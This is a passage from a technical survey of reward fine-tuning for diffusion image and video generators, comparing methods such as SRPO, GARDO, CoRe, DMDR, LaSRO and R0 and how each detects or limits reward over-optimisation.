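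AIG assumes that each of the original model's layouts has a high-reward version nearby. This is plausible for changes of style but often false for counts and positions, and AIG improved prompt match only slightly. AIG also leaves the last sampling steps to the fine-tuned model, so its images can keep any gloss or cartoon style added in those steps. On photo prompts, AIG's images matched the prompt slightly less well than images from LoRA scaling, because they kept more of the cartoonish look that reward training had added.

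### SRPO's relative reward

SRPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, aims to remove the bias from the reward before training on it. It scores each image twice with the same reward model, once with a desired description $c_1$ and once with an undesired one $c_2$, and trains on the difference:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x) = r(x, c_1) - r(x, c_2)$$

For example, $c_1$ could be the prompt with "Realistic photo" in front, and $c_2$ the same prompt with "CG Render" in front.

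Suppose the score is the sum of a useful part and a bias that depends only on the image, $r(x,c) = q(x,c) + b(x)$. The bias then cancels, both in the reward and in its gradient:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x) = q(x,c_1) - q(x,c_2), \qquad \nabla r_{\text{rel}} = \nabla q(x,c_1) - \nabla q(x,c_2)$$

If red tones add 0.03 to an image's score under any description, the relative reward gives no reason to add red.

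A CLIP-based score is an inner product of an image embedding $f(x)$ and a text embedding $g(c)$, so the relative reward is $f(x)^\top\big(g(c_1) - g(c_2)\big)$. A change such as added gloss shifts the image embedding in some direction. Its effect cancels only if that direction is at right angles to the difference between the two text embeddings. Otherwise, gloss counts for more under one description than under the other:

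| Effect of gloss on $r(x,c_1)$ | Effect on $r(x,c_2)$ | Effect on the relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

In the middle row, training removes gloss, as the words "CG Render" are meant to do. In the last row, training still adds gloss. This could happen if the reward model had learned to associate the word "realistic" with glossy studio photographs.

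The subtraction can also remove useful information. Both descriptions contain the prompt, so if the prompt asks for a dog, drawing one raises both scores about equally and the relative reward does little to encourage it. This may be why SRPO left FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score almost unchanged, at 0.665 compared with 0.678.

Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that resembles classifier-free guidance, $k\,r(x,c_1) + (1-k)\,r(x,c_2)$. If $m$ is the average of the two scores and $d$ is the first score minus the second, this equals $m + (k-\tfrac12)\,d$. The average restores the credit for matching the prompt, but it also restores the shared bias. A larger $k$ gives the difference more weight relative to the average.

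The reward model must also handle the added words well. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like artefacts. The aesthetic predictor takes no text, so Shen and colleagues instead subtracted its score for a slightly noisy copy of the image. Their example pictures suggest that this also reduced reward hacking.

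### Several rewards at once

A second reward can penalise a shortcut that the first does not, but Liang and colleagues found in *Explicit Critic Guidance* that this only delays reward hacking. This is expected from the earlier collapse argument, because a weighted sum of fixed rewards is itself a fixed reward, with its own errors and highest-scoring image.

Combining rewards also slows progress on each. After 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together gave a GenEval score of 0.924 and an HPSv2.1 score of 0.313. Training on GenEval alone gave a GenEval score of 0.976, and training on HPSv2.1 alone gave an HPSv2.1 score of 0.364.

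Shen and colleagues object that combining rewards only offsets one bias with another. For instance, developers may use CLIP similarity, which favours dark images, to offset HPSv2.1's preference for saturated ones. The two biases cancel only if they are opposite and the weights are right. If both rewards favour smooth skin, adding them leaves that bias intact.

### GARDO: a penalty for doubtful scores

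He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use extra reward models to decide which images need a KL penalty. They designed the method for reinforcement learning. For each image in a batch, the program computes its win rate, the share of other images that it beats, under the training reward and under two auxiliary rewards. The doubt about its score is

$$U = w_{\text{trained}} - \text{average}(w_{\text{auxiliary}})$$

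An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary rewards has a doubt of 0.70. Only the most doubtful images, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty. Win rates can also be compared across reward models that use different scales.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current generator, so that the penalty doesn't limit later improvement. It gives more weight to good images that look different from the others for the same prompt, as measured with the vision network DINOv3.

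He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks for 2,000 steps, with the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as auxiliary rewards:

| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
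| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, a metric it did not use in training, at the same GenEval score. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 higher, but at a much lower GenEval score. The diversity figure is less convincing because it is based on the same DINOv3 features that GARDO rewards.

When He and colleagues trained on text rendering instead, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. Replacing the reference model may contribute to such drift, because nothing then limits how far the model can move in total from the original.

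The same selection could work with reward gradients, because the auxiliary models only switch the penalty on or off and need no derivatives. But it can detect only errors that the auxiliary models do not share with the training reward. Rewards for object checks and text rendering are very different from the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If the training reward were HPSv2.1 instead, all three models might score the same glossy picture highly, and the penalty would stay off.

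### CoRe: a reward that changes with the generator

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the generator moves away from the images it learned from. *CoRe*, published in September 2026, measures this for a latent reward model and the video generator Wan2.1, in its version with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Updates | Reward | Videos with substantial motion (%) | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
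|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

This run also included the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos. Without that loss, the reward levelled off near its maximum within about 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by update 100.

CoRe retrains the reward model as the generator changes. One iteration works as follows:

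1. Generate new videos, and train the reward model to score preferred real videos above them. Also train it to score preferred real videos above less preferred real ones, so that it learns quality as well as the difference between real and generated. Repeat this ten times.
2. Freeze the reward model and update the generator once. Its loss is a hinge whose threshold is the score of a real video for the same prompt, at the same noise level.
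3. In the same update, pull the generated video's features towards those of the real one, and include the flow-matching loss.

The moving, relative threshold is easier to reach than a fixed one. Real and generated videos both scored about 0.55, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 would have pushed the generator to raise its score at every step. With the moving threshold, the reward loss was zero on 44% of steps.

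Retraining the reward was not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation. With a fixed target and no pull towards real features, the share of moving videos reached 90% after 300 updates but fell to 19% after 750. With CoRe's full method, the share was 87% after 600 updates, and the average over six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original model.

That improvement in the average is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists two runs of the full method at 600 updates, with averages of only 81.4 and 81.0. Both produced videos with more motion than the original model's but lower imaging quality. The evidence that CoRe avoids a collapse into still videos is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves overall quality. CoRe also needs real videos that match the training prompts, and it has not been tested on larger generators.

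### Detecting over-optimisation

The usual test scores the images with a reward model not used in training. This fails when the two models share a bias, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev. HPSv2.1 was the training reward, and the last column gives the percentage of images that annotators rated excellent for realism.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval | Realism |
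|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.87 | 0.678 | 8.2 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.90 | 0.656 | 5.5 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 6.02 | 0.585 | 5.3 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 6.03 | 0.668 | 5.9 |

All three held-out rewards rose for every fine-tuned model, while realism fell. Scores on GenEval, which is not a preference model, also fell. A held-out measure should therefore work differently from the training reward, and preferably test for the specific fault that a developer expects.

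Shen and colleagues built one such measure from HPSv2.1 itself, by subtracting an image's score as a "CG Render" from its score as a "Realistic photo". The difference fell for DanceGRPO and Direct-Align but rose slightly for ReFL, so the measure would have missed ReFL's decline. It is also unsuitable for judging SRPO, because SRPO trains on nearly the same quantity.

Another check is to score real examples with the same reward. After 500 updates against CoRe's fixed reward, generated videos scored 0.75 on average and real ones 0.55. When generated videos outscore real ones by that much, the generator is more likely exploiting an error in the reward than making better videos.

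Some quality measures improve because the model is failing. As CoRe's fixed-reward generator stopped producing motion, its subject consistency score rose, because this measure compares the frames of a video and the frames of a still video are identical.

Diversity needs its own measures, and these can disagree. FID compares the fine-tuned model's images with the original's, so it rises if every picture becomes more colourful, even when the pictures are as varied as before. Jena and colleagues therefore proposed a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the image features spread:

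$$\sum_i \big(\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}} - \lambda_i^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the features along their main directions, in order of size. A shift that affects all images equally does not change the distance. But the distance also does not depend on what varies, so a model that replaced varied poses with equally varied backgrounds could score perfectly.

Human raters can notice faults that no one thought to measure, if they see the right comparison. They need to see several images for the same prompt at once to judge variety, and Jena and colleagues showed nine from each model. Raters can judge whether fine-tuning helped only if they also see the original model's images. Asking separately about realism, prompt match and beauty also helps, because a glossy picture may do well on one and badly on another.

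## Reward gradients in few-step and one-step generators

Direct-gradient training is difficult mostly because the sampling chain is long. Some generators need only one to four steps, so it is practical to compute their exact reward gradient. Developers make these generators by distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce in a few steps what a "teacher" model does in many. They can add the reward to the distillation loss or apply it after distillation. Researchers disagree about how well the distillation loss prevents reward hacking, and one group argues that a strong reward makes that loss unnecessary.

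### Two kinds of distillation

Consistency distillation trains a network $f_\theta(x_t, t)$ to jump from any point on the teacher's sampling path to the image at the end of that path. The program adds noise to a real image to get $x_t$, then uses the teacher to take one deterministic step to a less noisy latent $\hat{x}_s$. The student should predict the same image from both:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = d\big(f_\theta(x_t, t),\; \text{sg}(f_{\bar\theta}(\hat{x}_s, s))\big)$$

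Here $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\bar\theta$ is a running average of the student's weights. At the lowest noise level the network returns its input unchanged, which anchors the predictions at all other levels.

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares the student's images with the teacher's as distributions. The program adds noise to a student's image and uses two diffusion models to estimate the score at the noisy latent $x_t$. The score is the gradient of the log-probability density, which equals the predicted noise divided by $-\sigma_t$. One of the two models is the frozen teacher. The other estimates the student's score, which has no closed form, and *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) describes how this "fake" model keeps training on the student's latest images. The student's gradient is, up to a weight for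 each noise level,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{dm}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\right]$$

Descending this gradient moves the student's images towards regions where the teacher's distribution has more probability than the student's.

### What a short chain changes

A one-step generator computes $x_0 = G_\theta(x_N)$, so its reward gradient is

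$$\nabla_\theta r = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}$$

The reward gradient of a one-step generator is exact, contains no Jacobian of a later step, and requires the activations of only one network evaluation. With four steps, the longest product in the gradient has three Jacobians.

The one-number sampler shows how much this helps. With $a = -4$, the teacher multiplies its starting value by 16. Suppose a student does the same in one or more equal steps and adds a trainable number $\theta$ at each step:

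| Student | Multiplier at each step | Contributions to $dx_0/d\theta$, first step to last |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 1 |
| Two steps | 4 | 4, 1 |
| Four steps | 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |

A shorter chain amplifies the first step's contribution less, but each step's output is more sensitive to small changes in its input. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, measured this sensitivity in a consistency model and found that it increased with the noise level. The second step of a two-step generator starts from a very noisy latent, so its single Jacobian can still be large.

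Distillation also makes intermediate predictions easier to score. A many-step model's one-step prediction is blurry at high noise, while a well-trained student predicts a clear image at every step. ReFL's gradient can therefore reach the first step of a few-step generator without passing through the later ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason ReFL worked best when they trained four-step students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*. ReFL raised the students' human preference score (HPS) from 0.288 to 0.321, while GRPO raised it to 0.314 and DPO to 0.308.

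### Adding a reward to consistency distillation

Consistency distillation already computes a one-step image in every update, so scoring that image requires no extra sampling. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, simply subtracted its reward from the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cons}} - \lambda\, r\big(f_\theta(x_t, t),\, c\big)$$

"Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation" distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 into students that sample in two or four steps, training them for 10,000 iterations on eight A100 GPUs. People preferred two-step images from the student trained with HPSv2.1 as the reward model to the teacher's 50-step images.

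A student trained on plain CLIP similarity did even better with four steps. On the HPSv2 test prompts, people preferred its pictures to the teacher's 59.4% of the time and to an ordinary consistency model's 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% and 69.0% for the HPSv2.1 student. (The paper mislabels one of the two students, but its later discussion makes clear that the CLIP student did better.) The HPSv2.1 student gained more in visual appeal than in prompt match.

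Automatic scores gave a different ranking. The table shows the HPSv2.1 score averaged over four prompt styles and the FID between generated images and real photographs. All the students use four steps.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 0.251 | 12.7 |
| Student without a reward | 0.202 | 19.1 |
| Student, CLIP | 0.275 | 19.2 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 | 0.340 | 25.1 |
| Student, ImageReward | 0.317 | 42.7 |
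| Student, HPSv2.1 through a proxy | 0.282 | 17.5 |
| Student, ImageReward through a proxy | 0.269 | 17.2 |

Training with ImageReward covered the pictures in high-frequency noise, which explains the FID of 42.7. HPSv2.1 still scored these pictures far above the teacher's. Li and colleagues suspect that resizing hides the noise from the reward model. That would explain why the score didn't fall, but not why the noise appeared, because the other rewards also shrink the picture and caused no noise even at very high reward weights. Instead, training with HPSv2.1 led to repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIP similarity to pictures with the prompt's words written in them.

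The last two rows use a latent reward model as a proxy for the original one. In each iteration, the program takes a real image, the student's prediction and the running-average student's prediction, and forms three pairs from them. It trains the proxy to match the original reward model's preference within each pair:

$$L_{\text{proxy}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{proxy}}\,\|\,\text{sg}(P_{\text{reward}})\big)$$

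$P_{\text{proxy}}$ and $P_{\text{reward}}$ are the two models' probabilities of preferring each image in a pair. The student then follows only the proxy's gradient.

The proxy removed the noise and lowered FID below that of the student trained without a reward. But it lost much of the gain in HPSv2.1, so part of the benefit may come from weaker optimisation. The human study compared only the students trained directly on CLIP and HPSv2.1, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer images from the student trained with the proxy.

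### Combining a reward with distribution matching

Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, applied reward gradients to one-step generators that had already gone through distillation. The method maximises the reward while penalising the student's divergence from the teacher at every noise level:

$$L = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0, c)] + \int w(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_t \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid c)\big)\,dt$$

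The gradient of the second term is the distribution-matching gradient, so the method also needs a fake model. This term compares the generated images after adding noise to them. The usual velocity penalty acts on the sampling process instead, and Passaro and colleagues criticise it for this.

The optimum differs from the tilted distribution because added noise reduces the difference between two distributions. In the earlier one-number example, the teacher's images have mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is $x$, and the tilted distribution has mean 1. If $\lambda = 1$ and the flow-matching noise levels all have equal weight, the integrated penalty is half the ordinary KL penalty, so the optimal student has mean 2.

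Luo trained students of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α, a transformer model with 0.6 billion parameters, using ImageReward. The table gives the results for PixArt-α, with classifier-free guidance at a scale of 4.5 for the distillation:

| Generator | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 25 steps | 0.82 | 6.01 | 0.227 | 31.20 |
| One step, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.74 | 5.91 | 0.225 | 31.04 |
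| One step, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 6.03 | 0.224 | 30.76 |
| One step, $\lambda = 10$ | 1.24 | 6.19 | 0.225 | 30.80 |

The training reward rose by 0.5, but PickScore did not change and the CLIP score fell slightly. In the examples, a high reward weight made photographs look like bright paintings. Luo chose $\lambda$ by comparing pictures like these, along with automatic scores.

Luo also proved that classifier-free guidance can act as a reward in this objective. Consider the implicit reward

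$$r_{\text{guide}}(x_0, c) = \int w(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid c)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)}\,dt$$

which is high for images that the teacher considers much likelier with the prompt than without it. Training on this reward with weight $\lambda$ gives the same gradient as distilling a teacher with a guidance scale of $1+\lambda$. A student of a guided teacher has therefore already had a form of reward training.

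Jiang and colleagues' method, DMDR, also adds a reward to distribution matching, but starts before the student can make good pictures. The first stage multiplies each image's distribution-matching gradient by $e^{r/b}$, where $b$ is the highest reward in the batch. This needs no reward gradient, which would be unreliable while the pictures are still poor. The second stage adds the reward gradient itself:

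$$L = L_{\text{dm}} - \lambda\, r(x_0, c)$$

The weights in the first stage are mild. If a batch's best HPSv2.1 score is 0.32, an image that scores 0.25 still gets 80% of the best image's weight. Training can also still end at the teacher's distribution, because reweighting leaves the gradient at zero wherever the two score functions are equal. This fits the experiments, in which the first stage sped up early learning, but progress then levelled off until Jiang and colleagues added the reward gradient.

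Researchers trained one- and four-step students of Stable Diffusion XL, and four-step students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large, using a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity as the reward. In one comparison on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, generating training images took 0.4 to 1.2 seconds with the few-step generator and 9 to 11 seconds with the many-step model. Distilling and reward-tuning together reached an HPS of 0.314, compared with 0.304 for reward-tuning the many-step model and then distilling it.

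### LaSRO: rewards without a derivative

Two-step generators are particularly hard to train with policy gradients. A consistency model adds fresh noise only between its two steps, so the second step is deterministic and a policy gradient cannot train it. With so little randomness, samples from the same starting noise also look much alike. A slight change in the latent entering the second step can change the reward drastically, which makes the gradient estimates noisy.

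Jia and colleagues' method, LaSRO, replaces the reward with a learned differentiable one. The stand-in uses part of Stable Diffusion XL's denoising network with a small scoring network on top. Training works as follows:

1. Generate several images for a prompt, keeping the outputs of both the first and the second step.
2. Decode and score them with the true reward, and train the stand-in to rank the latents in the same order.
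3. Update the generator with the stand-in's gradient, then collect new images and update the stand-in, and repeat.

The generator's loss scores both outputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and keeps the consistency loss:

$$L = c\,L_{\text{cons}} - c_1\,S[\hat{r}(z_1)] - c_2\,S[\hat{r}(z_2)]$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the stand-in, $c$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights, and $S$ normalises and clips the score to keep training stable.

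The main test treated ImageReward as a black box with no usable derivative. The base model was a consistency model distilled from SSD-1B, a smaller version of Stable Diffusion XL. On prompts from a different collection, LaSRO raised the two-step ImageReward score from 0.781 to 0.998. A variant of DDPO reached 0.830, and retraining on the model's own best images reached 0.836. LaSRO's one-step images scored 0.946, which was also higher than the original model's two-step score. On SDXL-Turbo, LaSRO raised the two-step score from 0.839 to 0.957.

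LaSRO also improved scores on two non-differentiable rewards. One uses a question-answering model to check whether each object in the prompt is present in the image and has the right attributes. The other compares the prompt with a generated caption of the image.

Jia and colleagues also tested ImageReward's true gradient in place of the stand-in's, and the results were worse. They suggest the stand-in is more robust to noise in the reward.

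### Does distillation restrain reward hacking?

The clearest evidence that the distribution-matching loss helps prevent overfitting to the reward comes from Jiang and colleagues. They distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1,000 iterations, then trained it on HPSv2.1 with ReFL, with and without the loss. Without it, the training reward rose highest, but the reward on test prompts levelled off and the score on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of prompt match, collapsed. With it, both test scores kept improving.

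The protection depends on the reward weight. These four-step students were trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity:

| Reward weight $\lambda$ | HPS | PickScore | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 22.31 | 85.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.321 | 22.49 | 85.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.329 | 22.47 | 85.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.328 | 22.11 | 82.48 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 did not increase the reward and lowered prompt match by 2.6 points. *Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DMDR for simply adding the two losses, because their gradients can conflict and lead to reward hacking. It instead proposes a reward gradient that agrees with the direction of distillation.

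Consistency distillation seems to restrain reward hacking less than distribution matching does, since Li and colleagues kept the consistency loss throughout and training with ImageReward still produced noise. This may be partly because the consistency loss compares the student mainly with a running average of itself, so an artefact that appears in both predictions adds little to the loss. Distribution matching compares the student's images directly with the teacher's distribution, where the same artefact would be improbable.

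Jia and colleagues did not see this noise, even with ImageReward's own gradient, and attribute the difference to applying the reward after distillation instead of during it. But Jiang and colleagues also applied the reward after distillation, and their student model hacked the reward when they dropped the distillation loss. For LaSRO, Jia and colleagues kept that loss, clipped the reward, and chose checkpoints by FID, any of which could have helped prevent the noise. The timing of the reward therefore probably matters less than the measures that limit its influence.

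None of these methods preserves image variety well. Jiang and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images. The original model scored 0.684, the distilled student without a reward 0.566, and DMDR 0.555 at a reward weight of 0.5. About nine tenths of the drop at that weight came from distillation itself. Raising the weight to 1 lowered the score to 0.527.

### Can a strong reward replace distillation?

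Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* that the reward drives most of the training in these methods and the distillation loss is a compute-intensive regulariser. They reran Diff-Instruct++ and found that the reward's gradient was much larger than the distillation gradient throughout training. When they used HPSv2.1 as the reward, both Diff-Instruct++ and Li and colleagues' method collapsed and produced badly distorted images.

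Their own method, R0, has no distillation loss. It starts with the weights of a many-step model, samples in four steps and backpropagates the reward through all of them. The loss is

$$L = \omega\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2 - \sum_k \frac{\omega_k\, r_k(x_0, c)}{\text{sg}\big(\lVert\partial r_k/\partial x_0\rVert\big)} + \omega_g\,L_{\text{guide}}$$

The first term keeps the weights close to the original ones, $\theta_0$. The second divides each reward by the length of its gradient, so that no reward dominates. The third moves the image in the direction given by classifier-free guidance. R0 also varies the amount of fresh noise in the sampler during training. A faster variant, R0+, picks one of the four steps at random, stops the gradient from reaching earlier steps and scores the clean image predicted at the chosen step, much as ReFL does.

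| Generator | Steps | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Realistic Vision) | 25 | 0.302 | 0.81 | 34.28 | 29.1 |
| Li and colleagues' method, rerun | 4 | 0.314 | 0.67 | 29.14 | 52.0 |
| Diff-Instruct++, rerun | 4 | 0.318 | 0.72 | 29.22 | 55.5 |
| R0 | 4 | 0.337 | 1.22 | 32.13 | 33.8 |
| R0+ | 4 | 0.344 | 1.27 | 32.97 | 37.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 28 | 0.314 | 1.07 | 34.13 | 28.7 |
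| R0 | 4 | 0.340 | 1.13 | 33.89 | 32.0 |

R0 clearly did better than the reruns of the two older methods, and its FID stayed fairly close to the original model's. R0 shows that reward training can turn a many-step model into a usable four-step one without a fake model or real images. A member of the R0 team developed Diff-Instruct++, so unfamiliarity with that method is unlikely to explain its poor result.

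The collapse of Li and colleagues' method is less convincing as a general finding. The R0 paper treats HPSv2.1 as a new reward for this method, but Li and colleagues had already used it, and people preferred the resulting pictures to the teacher's. The reward weight or the base model may have caused the collapse. The size of the gradients is also weak evidence because it depends on the reward weight, which the developer chooses. The original Diff-Instruct++ experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, used weights of 100 and 1,000.

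R0 also relies on much more than rewards. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalty on changing the weights, the generator easily drifted to bad images, even with several rewards. A single reward left the colours oversaturated. The guidance term, like distribution matching, needs the original diffusion model to evaluate noisy versions of the student's images. The proof in the Diff-Instruct++ paper shows that this term is part of what a student learns from a guided teacher. R0 therefore drops the comparison between the student's and teacher's distributions but keeps the teacher's weights and guidance.

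Research on distillation without explicit rewards also supports the R0 team's view of the distillation loss. According to *$R_\text{dm}$* (2026), an analysis called Decoupled DMD found that guidance drives most of the generation in DMD, while distribution matching acts as a regulariser. However, this guidance comes from the diffusion model, not from a model of human preference.

The argument for R0 also assumes that different rewards produce different artefacts, so that only good images score well on all of them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several existing rewards with a separate detector, a vision-language model prompted to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. Training on these rewards did not meaningfully increase the share of probability the detector gave to "no", so combining them is unlikely to remove the artefacts.

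### Few-step against many-step generators

LeapAlign argues that reward training is less important for few-step models because they produce lower-quality images and follow prompts less closely than many-step models. It therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on methods for long chains.

Their premise holds for ordinary distillation. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a four-step student trained with DMD2, an improved version of DMD, had an HPS of 0.274, compared with 0.284 for the 50-step teacher. Reward training reversed the order. DMDR's four-step students also beat their teachers on two benchmarks outside the training reward:

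| Base model | GenEval, teacher | GenEval, student | DPG-Bench, teacher | DPG-Bench, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.55 | 0.57 | 74.65 | 76.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.62 | 0.65 | 84.08 | 85.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.71 | 0.72 | 84.12 | 85.33 |

The GenEval gains are small, and all three students were worse than their teachers at putting objects in the requested positions. The comparison also favours the students, because the teachers had no reward training. Many-step models trained with ReFL are fairer opponents:

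| Generator | Steps | HPS | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, ReFL | 50 | 0.332 | 22.81 | 5.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, DMDR | 4 | 0.330 | 22.71 | 6.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, ReFL | 50 | 0.321 | 22.01 | 5.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, DMDR | 4 | 0.321 | 22.49 | 5.89 |

The four-step students nearly matched the 50-step models on HPS. Their variety was also similar on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with an LPIPS of 0.555 for DMDR and 0.560 for ReFL. Few-step generators are already in practical use. Jiang and colleagues show images from Z-Image-Turbo, which was distilled with Decoupled DMD and DMDR.

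These results weaken the case for neglecting few-step models, but they don't show that few-step models match the best many-step ones. ReFL trains only late steps, and newer methods such as LeapAlign improve many-step models further. The comparison also rests on automatic scores, some of which served as training rewards. Participants in the human study by Li and colleagues preferred two-step pictures to 50-step ones, but the study used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the 50-step teacher had no reward training.
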